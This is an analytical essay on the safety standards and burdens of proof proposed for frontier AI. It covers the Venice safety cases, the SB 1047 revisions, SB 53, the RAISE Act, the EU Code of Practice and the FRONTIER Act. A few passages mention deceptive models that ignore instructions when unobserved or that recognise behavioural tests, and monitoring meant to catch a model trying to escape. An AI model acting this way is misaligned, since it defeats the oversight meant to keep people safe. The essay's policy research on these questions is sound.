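The early-warning thresholds mark levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line, meaning something no AI system should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing six months earlier, gives examples. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing. Above them, the signatories consider testing insufficient because it gives only a coarse picture of a model. Independent auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records.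 After release, automated checks would confirm that the safety case's assumptions still held, and would safely shut down a model operating outside its intended setting.

A developer must demonstrate safety to a national authority, and governments could also require independent experts to approve the case before further training or deployment. The definition refers to the whole scientific community, and the signatories do not say whose view prevails if these groups disagree. An authority could appoint five experts who all approve a case that most of the field would reject. Most scientists will probably never see the full evidence, since some of it would help people build weapons or steal models. The appointed experts would therefore have to judge whether their colleagues would be convinced if they could see it.

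The magazine version, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, is worded differently and says the safety case must show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm". That phrase describes the risk tolerance r, while "convince the scientific community" describes the confidence c. Neither version gives a number for r or c.

### Affirmative safety

Three months before Venice, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearer division of labour between developers and regulators. Its six authors include David Krueger of the University of Cambridge and Simeon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI. The paper argues that developers should present "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds", while a regulator chooses the categories of risk and sets a threshold for each. Its illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled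 biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock.

The government therefore sets r, and the developer bears the burden of proof. But the examples don't specify whether the probability applies to each model or each year. If 1 in 100,000 applies to each model and companies release 50 models a year, the yearly risk could reach about 1 in 2,000. The paper also doesn't specify how sure the regulator must be that a risk is below its threshold.

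They insist that a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He warned that a fault that had not caused a disaster on earlier flights could still cause one on the next, unless engineers completely understood it.

Much of the paper is about what could show such understanding. In one proposed test, a developer receives 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number of them would ignore instructions if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer must identify these by examining only the models' internal workings. Success would be valuable because a deceptive model can pass a behavioural test by recognising it. In 2024, however, the authors knew of no findings from this kind of research that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.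 They would also accept evidence about how the developer trained the model and runs its organisation, including its security, safety culture and emergency plans.

This standard doesn't require scientists to agree. If they are divided, the regulator decides whether the developer has made its case, and an inconclusive case fails.

### What safety engineers find missing

The Venice signatories describe their kind of safety case as common practice in other safety-critical fields. Feakins and colleagues are less sure that AI researchers follow that practice. In their account, AI researchers have taken the definition of a safety case, the diagrams that link claims to evidence, and the authority gained from decades of use in industries such as nuclear power. But that history supports safety cases for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the methods those industries used.

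One missing method is hazard analysis. Safety engineers first list what could cause harm, then eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the others. Someone responsible for the system then formally accepts the remaining risk. Work on frontier AI tends to start from catastrophic outcomes, which leaves it unclear what counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard only once it could do billions of dollars of damage, or only if it is also superintelligent and scheming. They also ask who should decide.

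They also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is linked directly to evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

They recommend a single argument that covers a model's whole life, with a running log of hazards and, eventually, industry standards like those for cars. Their example is knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer can't remove all such knowledge from the training data, because there is too much data to check. So it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records who accepted the remaining risk and why. Under this approach, a developer would have to consider the danger before training, earlier than the Venice rule on deployment requires.

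This would make safety cases more thorough but would not show how convincing they must be. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and report that both fields accept qualitative arguments. The Venice signatories, who ask for a quantitative analysis, may therefore be asking for more than safety engineers think is possible.

Extinction poses a further problem for any standard based on risk. If its severity is infinite, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle eases this problem. But the principle helps only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm, because no cost of reducing the risk is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

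They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for a similar reason and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

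### Scientific consensus as a condition

The Statement on Superintelligence goes further than the Venice proposal because it would apply to development as well as release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched it on October 22, 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the full text, a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably". Superintelligence here means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

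More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures. The signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

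The signatories do not all mean the same thing by "safely". When he signed, Bengio called for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which sounds like zero risk. Russell described the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk should be very low but not zero. A future panel could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether the condition had been met.

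The statement does not specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support. A poll the institute published with it found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The poll shows support for that condition, but a government would still need a way to find out whether scientists had agreed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests more concrete conditions for lifting such a prohibition. The research field would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. There would also need to be strong controls on misuse and a single development project under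 global monitoring. A track record is easier to check than general agreement, although someone would still have to decide which successes count.

Later statements have mostly repeated the test or called for institutions that could apply one. In March 2026, Bengio, Russell, Bannon and many organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets almost the same condition but requires consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, rather than that it "will" be. This wording is weaker because experts might agree that a careful team could develop it safely while doubting that a particular company would. The declaration also calls for review before development of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable.

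In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. They set no standard for when anyone should slow down or resume. In October, around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They also want AI breaches made public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The Statement on Superintelligence names no judge, and such a body could fill that role.

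### When 80% of experts are satisfied

Suppose 80% of the relevant experts are satisfied that a planned system is safe and 20% expect it to cause a catastrophe. By a simple count, four to one looks like a broad consensus. But suppose also that each satisfied expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and each worried expert puts it at 60%. The median estimate is 0.1%, while the average is:

**0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 60% ≈ 12%**

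Almost all of that 12% average comes from the worried minority. For the average to fall to 1%, that minority would have to shrink to about 1.5% of the field.

A government that follows the majority on a scientific question can usually correct a mistake later, but not after a catastrophe, so the average seems a better guide than the count. However, an average gives a small group nearly a veto, which makes the choice of experts very important. If 400 of 1,000 experts work for AI companies, and 95% of those employees and 70% of the others are satisfied, then 80% are satisfied overall. Excluding the employees because of their financial interest lowers the figure to 70%, and also removes many of the people who know the systems best.

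Asking why the minority disagrees would help. Some might doubt a particular claim in the safety case, such as that monitoring would catch a model trying to escape, and the developer could then test that claim. Others might believe that people can never control anything much smarter than themselves, and evidence about one system is unlikely to persuade them. The majority's reasons matter too. If hundreds of satisfied experts all rely on the same tests by the developer, their agreement adds little to what the tests already showed.

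The Venice definition suits this kind of inquiry better than the Statement on Superintelligence because it concerns whether an argument is convincing, not how many people agree. But someone must still decide when a developer has answered an objection, whereas under the Statement the prohibition continues while experts remain divided.

Scientists are currently divided on the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The question was about AI in general, though, so the same people might respond differently to a detailed safety case for one system.

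### Is it an indefinite ban?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft America's AI Action Plan, thinks a prohibition with this condition would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, he argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Governments could exempt one approved group, but he thinks this would give that group a dangerous monopoly.

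Ball adds that nobody can prove a negative. American aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that parts such as turbine blades meet technical standards, not to prove that a plane will never crash. He also worries that industries threatened by AI would use a broad licensing system to block useful products, for instance by demanding proof that a model will not eliminate jobs. According to Mowshowitz, Ball would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban, because his concern was the "until proven safe" part. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions.

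Tegmark answers that the law would not have to demand proof, or even define superintelligence. A company would estimate the harms and benefits of its system and present them to independent experts with no financial stake, as drug companies do. If its case wasn't convincing, it could return with a better one. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

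The argument for putting the burden on developers is that they create the risk, while everyone else would share the harm. Tegmark accepts that societies learned to regulate cars by learning from accidents, but thinks this stops working when even one mistake would be unacceptable. Ball concedes that if an AI model helped someone cause a pandemic with $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and still not fully compensate the victims. He still expects good standards to emerge from experience over a decade or more, possibly after superintelligence exists. Relying on experience is reasonable only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

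Ball is probably right that these standards would work as a ban at first, at least for the most capable systems. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. The ban's length would depend on how much researchers could learn from weaker models. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep using existing AI but prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of their estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, and expect the halt might last decades.

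If lessons from weaker models do not carry over to superintelligence, nobody could meet the condition without first breaking the prohibition. But without a prohibition, a company would know just as little, and would learn whether its system was safe only after building it. Ball's point about evidence is therefore a better argument for developing AI in contained stages than for letting companies proceed freely. The Venice proposal already has stages, since developers need to do only light testing until a model reaches an early-warning threshold. Its signatories also want funding for independent safety and verification research to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development, which would give developers a better chance of eventually meeting the standard.

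## "Reasonable assurance" in California's SB 1047

California came close to writing a confidence standard for frontier AI into law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on February 7. It applied only to the largest models, which from June meant those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Its drafters wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

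Legislators changed the standard three times before they passed the bill at the end of August. The standard depended on what a model could do in early drafts, on the risk it posed in a later draft, and mostly on how carefully its developer behaved in the final version.

| Version | What a developer had to show | When, and to whom | Safety margin and later changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | To gain an exemption, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one | Before training, or after training and testing; certified to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | A "reasonable margin for safety"; abilities that others could unlock later also counted |
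| June 5 | To gain an exemption, "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one | As in March | As in March |
| June committee version | Reasonable assurance that its models, and modified copies of them, would pose no unreasonable risk of critical harm | In a written protocol before training; certified to the Division every year | No separate margin; tests had to assess the risks of later changes |
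| August | Reasonable care to avoid producing models that pose such a risk | In a written protocol before training; a yearly statement to the attorney general | No separate margin; tests had to assess the risks of later changes |

Suppose a developer trains a model that passes every safety test for help with weapons, but independent experts still see a 5% chance that someone could fine-tune it (train it further on new data) to give real, hard-to-find help with a biological weapon. Whether the developer meets the standard depends on which version of the bill applies.

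### Ruling out a dangerous ability

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the bill's March 20 version. That version required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if it could enable one of the harms listed in the bill in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. This included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

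A developer that could make the "reasonably exclude" determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train or release a model, but only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also needed protections against theft, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model and could then try again to make the determination.

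The model in the example would almost certainly not have qualified for lighter regulation. Its developer could hardly claim to have ruled out a possibility that experts put at 1 in 20, even with good results from the unmodified model. Before training, the developer would not have those results and would have to argue from the planned model's size and what similar models could do.

Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a letter from a technology industry group, objected that developers would have to judge a model's abilities before anyone could know them, including abilities that other people might add. The group concluded that a positive determination appeared "effectively impossible". This may well have been right for the most capable models, but a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it took the precautions.

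### Less than practical certainty

By May, the drafters had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". On June 5, they replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added a definition under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". American nuclear regulators already used the phrase. They may license a reactor to operate only after finding "reasonable assurance" that operating it will not endanger public health and safety.

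The definition puts the required confidence c below practical certainty but sets no minimum, so a court could have accepted 70% or insisted on 98%.

In the example, the developer could argue that it was 95% sure and that the bill did not require certainty. A critic could reply that nobody would call a 1 in 20 chance of enabling a biological attack reasonable. The definition does not settle this. But the safety margin weakens the developer's position, because the developer also had to give assurance that the model would not "come close" to a hazardous capability. If the experts put the chance of that at 15%, the developer's confidence in the whole claim would be at most 85%.

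The June 5 text was more specific about what happened if the developer was wrong. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had reached the wrong conclusion by ignoring a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk or weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. Ignoring the 5% warning would therefore be much riskier for the developer in the example if the warning came from a competitor's safety team than if it came from a few academics.

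A developer that made an honest mistake before training stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. This suggests the drafters expected some assurances to turn out false.

Developers without an exemption also needed protocols that provided reasonable assurance of one of two things: that the developer would neither produce a model with a hazardous capability nor enable others to make one from its model, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could therefore still meet the standard by showing that it could contain that capability.

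### From ability to risk

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption, in its analysis for a June 18 hearing. The committee thought that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing. It also saw little sense in exempting some models entirely from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky.

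The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22". CalChamber argued that a developer had to train a model to find out whether the model qualified, but could not train it until the developer knew. The first point is a good objection, but the second is wrong because the June 5 text allowed developers to train without the exemption if they took the required precautions.

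The committee's version required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or a modified copy of one, that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". A developer that could not write such a protocol could not legally begin training. The definition of reasonable assurance stayed the same, but developers could no longer qualify for lighter regulation by giving assurance about what their models could do.

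The change from ability to risk makes a large difference in the example, because a developer has much more control over risk. Suppose that the model does have the hidden ability, and that the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Say there is then a 10% chance that someone uses it to cause mass casualties. The overall chance is:

**5% × 10% = 0.5%, or 1 in 200**

If the developer instead keeps the weights on its own computers and screens every request to fine-tune the model, the 10% might fall to 0.1%. The overall chance would then be 1 in 20,000, a hundred times lower, even though the experts' 5% has not changed.

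The committee gave no figure for an unreasonable risk. A 1 in 200 risk of mass casualties seems clearly unreasonable. Even 1 in 20,000 is five times the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues used for AI-enabled biological weapons.

It is also unclear how the experts' 5% fits into this wording. The developer that publishes its weights could say that it is 95% sure the risk is close to zero, and that 95% is reasonable assurance. Or the remaining doubt could count as part of the risk, in which case the developer must show that a risk of 1 in 200 is reasonable. On the first interpretation, the case depends on the required confidence c, and on the second it depends on the risk tolerance r. The second protects the public better, because under it a developer cannot dismiss a possible catastrophe by saying that it is fairly sure it won't happen.

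The committee removed the separate margin for safety but kept the duty to assess what later modifications could do. It also made the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text). According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

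A model can pass every test and still leave experts worried about fine-tuning, because the developer can test a few modified versions but other people can make many more, and each may cost very little. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the thresholds from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

### The objection that nobody could prove safety

Protests against the bill centred on its requirement of reasonable assurance, according to TIME. Many opponents described this as a requirement for proof. Midha (2024) wrote in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that developers would have to "certify", before training a model, what it would not enable. Researchers at Caltech wrote in a letter that this degree of confidence was "virtually impossible".

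Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees with the Caltech researchers that nobody can guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model, since it is difficult even to find out everything a model can do. But it replies that the bill required no such guarantee. When the Caltech letter came out, the bill already stated that it did not require full or practical certainty.

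Opponents also combined the supposed duty to prove safety with the bill's penalty for perjury to warn that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse. Brookings points out that perjury in California requires knowingly stating a falsehood as true. A developer that was honestly 95% sure its model was safe, and said so, would not have committed perjury if the model proved unsafe. Wiener made the same argument in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), which Brookings quotes: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

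Some of the criticism was also out of date. On August 9, CalChamber (2024) was still telling its members that developers would have to make a positive safety determination before training, although the committee had removed that requirement in June.

The definition makes clear that the bill did not require proof, but it does less to address doubts that developers could reach even moderate confidence. CalChamber reported that academics from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had signed a statement criticising the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model. House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and considered the standards and tests the bill relied on badly underdeveloped.

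If these critics are right, the 5% in the example is unreliable. Another group of experts might say 1% or 30%, and the developer would have no good way to choose among the estimates. A standard that requires less than practical certainty still needs a way to tell whether a developer has met it.

The same ignorance is also a reason for caution. The critics showed that developers might not be able to give reasonable assurance, but they still needed to explain why a developer should go ahead without it. Their best reason was that the bill might hold up many harmless models and deprive society of their benefits.

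### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. One of its main objections was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", which meant that the state could seek large penalties from a company whose tests did not provide reasonable assurance, even if its model had harmed nobody.

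Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that AI safety was still original research. It said its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It argued that a state agency with less experience could easily require the wrong precautions.

The company proposed that each developer publish a protocol and choose what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care".

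Anthropic did not specifically ask legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill, but the change fits its proposal well. Before a release, the question is whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. After a disaster, the evidence has proved wrong or incomplete, and a court mainly needs to know whether the developer was at fault.

Legislators adopted many but not all of Anthropic's amendments in August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The company still worried that the attorney general could ask a court to act before any harm had occurred. It also had concerns about requiring auditors to check whether companies had taken "reasonable care", because the wording was ambiguous and a badly designed audit could miss the most important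 safety questions.

### From assurance to care

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gives the official reasons for the change. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. According to the overview, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The overview adds that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law, and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

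Accepting the first reason means accepting part of the critics' argument. If some harms are unforeseeable, a developer cannot promise that its evidence rules them out, but it can promise to look for them carefully.

A developer can take great care without gaining much assurance, because assurance depends on the evidence about the model rather than the developer's conduct. The developer in the example could hire the best outside testers, pay experts to try fine-tuning the model for weapons work, restrict access and record every disagreement, and the experts could still say 5% at the end. Conversely, a careless developer that ran no tests could gain assurance if an independent laboratory studied its model thoroughly and found it harmless.

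Reasonable care and reasonable assurance differ most when testing methods are poor. Aircraft engineers who take reasonable care usually get strong evidence that an aircraft is safe, because their methods work. But even the best tests of an AI model can miss a hidden ability, so a developer can do everything anyone knows how to do and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

A careful developer might decide against release for this reason, since reasonable care can include stopping. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thinks that a developer with no reasonable way to prevent an unreasonable risk should halt until it finds one. But he also describes reasonable care as balancing costs against benefits. A developer with an especially useful model could therefore argue that a reasonable company would have accepted the 5% chance, even though the model's usefulness is not evidence that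 it is safe.

The final text from the California Legislature listed four considerations for judging care, which were "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

The comparison with other developers could have lowered the standard. If no company had a good method for predicting what fine-tuning would unlock, the developer in the example would look no worse than its competitors. The comparison was not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless, but that would have been difficult in a new and technical field.

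The bill also kept a rule that a developer could not release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, however much care the developer had taken. The careful developer in the example might therefore still break the law by publishing the model's weights, because the 1 in 200 risk would remain. Under the amended bill, someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, and used enough computing power, would be responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications, which the experts in the example would probably worry about most.

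The rule against releasing a dangerous model did not settle cases where the evidence was inconclusive. In court, the state would normally have to prove a violation under any version. Under the June wording, weak evidence would tend to count against the developer, because the state could prove a violation by showing that the evidence behind a protocol was too weak to provide reasonable assurance. The August wording would tend to favour the developer in such cases, because the state would have to show that the developer had behaved carelessly or that the risk really was unreasonable.

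### What the change lost and gained

Brookings judges that the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care probably meant less rigour in safety and more legal certainty. Reasonable assurance would likely have required more care and more confidence, but reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. Mowshowitz, who supported the final bill, also calls reasonable care "a more relaxed standard".

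The gain in legal certainty was limited. Courts know how to judge whether someone took reasonable care, but they had very little experience applying that standard to frontier AI. Mowshowitz writes that the phrase ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide after hearing the arguments. A company could therefore be more confident about how a court would approach its case than about the outcome.

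The loss of rigour mattered most before any disaster had occurred. Brookings considers a different amendment the most significant, one that limited when the state could sue over careless safety practices that had not yet caused harm. Under the final text, the state could seek civil penalties only if a developer's violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, though the developer might also have to pay damages. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop before anyone was hurt, but Mowshowitz describes this as a high bar.

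These two amendments reinforced each other. A confidence standard is most useful before release, when a developer can still add safeguards or wait. The legislature weakened the standard and removed most of the penalties that could have enforced it at that stage. Before release, the bill now relied mainly on publicity and outside scrutiny. It required developers to publish redacted protocols, record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. For the developer in the example, these requirements might have mattered more than the wording of the standard, because outsiders would have had a better chance of learning about the 5% before the release.

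The softer wording did not satisfy the bill's firmest opponents. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledges that supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but says the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The letter quotes eight members of Congress from California who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes", an objection made earlier to the assurance standard, although the bill now required care instead.

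Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he warned could give the public a false sense of security. That objection would have applied equally to the June versions. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. No court ever had to decide how far short of practical certainty a reasonable assurance could fall.

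## Reasonable care, balancing and imminent danger in later laws and bills

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Neither SB 53 nor the final version of New York's RAISE Act sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Both rely on developers to choose a standard and keep to it. The European Union's Code of Practice is more demanding. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, but they differ greatly in what officials would first have to show.

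### Thresholds that developers choose

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law also requires risk disclosures and whistleblower protections (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*).

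The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets how large a harm must be to count, but not how likely the harm may be (r) or how sure the developer must be of its estimate (c).

Suppose company A publishes a rule that it will release a model only if it is 95% sure that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. Company B promises only to keep risks "manageable". Each then releases a model that it is 90% sure meets A's limit. A has broken the law, but B probably has not. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious company a reason to word its promises vaguely.

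Anthropic supported the bill because it feared that developers would otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Mandatory publication helps because customers and legislators can see that B's promise is vague, but they still can't make B adopt a stricter one.

The RAISE Act originally went further. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The rule resembled the one that remained in the final version of SB 1047, and it would have required the state to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable.

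Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers in New York will also have to publish frameworks and follow them. They will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

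The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. A developer that signs the code must set criteria in advance for judging whether each risk is acceptable, and must justify them. Most developers use tiers of capability, at least one of which the model must not have reached. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

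For example, a developer might decide that a model is acceptable if it scores below 60% on a virology troubleshooting test, with a margin of 15 points in case the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. A model that scores 50% would then fail, because the margin raises its score to 65%. The margin should be larger when the developer trusts its tests less, so weaker evidence makes it harder for a model to qualify for release.

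This rule comes closer than any other now in force to placing the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer chooses the 60% figure and the 15-point margin, and decides whether the model has passed. A company that wants to release the model could defend a 5-point margin instead.

The code is also voluntary. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code binds neither companies nor courts, although the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can argue that another method is good enough.

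### Benefits that outweigh the risk

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private bodies to assess the largest developers. These independent verification organisations would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

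The bill defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. The simplest interpretation is that a model passes if:

**expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens**

The highest acceptable probability of harm, r, is the expected benefit divided by the size of the harm, so it is not fixed and rises as a model becomes more useful.

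Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion a year, and the only foreseeable catastrophe is an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, the harm is $10 trillion. The model passes a balancing test if the yearly probability of the pandemic is below 2%.

A model with a 1% chance of causing this pandemic would therefore pass, because its expected harm of $100 billion is only half its expected benefits. It would be forbidden under the illustrative ceiling of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues used for AI-enabled biological weapons, because its risk is 1,000 times higher. If ten companies each had such a model, with independent risks, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a year would be nearly 10%, even though every model had passed.

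Balancing can also be the stricter approach. A model with expected benefits of only $50 million a year would fail even at a risk of 1 in 100,000, because its expected harm would be $100 million. The test also becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. If the catastrophe were the death of all 8 billion people, the $200 billion model would pass only if the risk were below 1 in 400,000, and counting future generations would lower that limit further. The test is most permissive when a very useful model could cause a disaster of limited scale. The $200 billion model would pass even if it were certain to contribute to a $1 billion cyberattack every year.

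Balancing has a good argument behind it, because withholding a useful model forgoes its benefits, including lives saved if the model would speed up the search for new medicines. Kaplan and Garrick's argument against fixed limits supports this approach, but they also call for a comparison with safer ways to get the same benefit, which the bill's definition does not require. Suppose the developer in the example could spend $1 billion on safeguards that cut the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 0.1%. The safeguards would reduce the expected harm by $90 billion, but the model passes without them. The British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable would require the developer to spend the money.

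The people who benefit may also be different from those who are harmed. Someone who never uses the model gets little of the $200 billion but would be as likely as anyone else to die in the pandemic. Much of the evidence about benefits would also come from the developer, which has a reason to be optimistic.

The bill handles marginal risk better than many company policies do. It excludes harm from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model" (general-purpose AI, including chatbots). A developer could therefore cite a textbook but probably not a rival's chatbot, which makes it harder for companies to excuse their models by citing one another's.

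### How a verifier would judge

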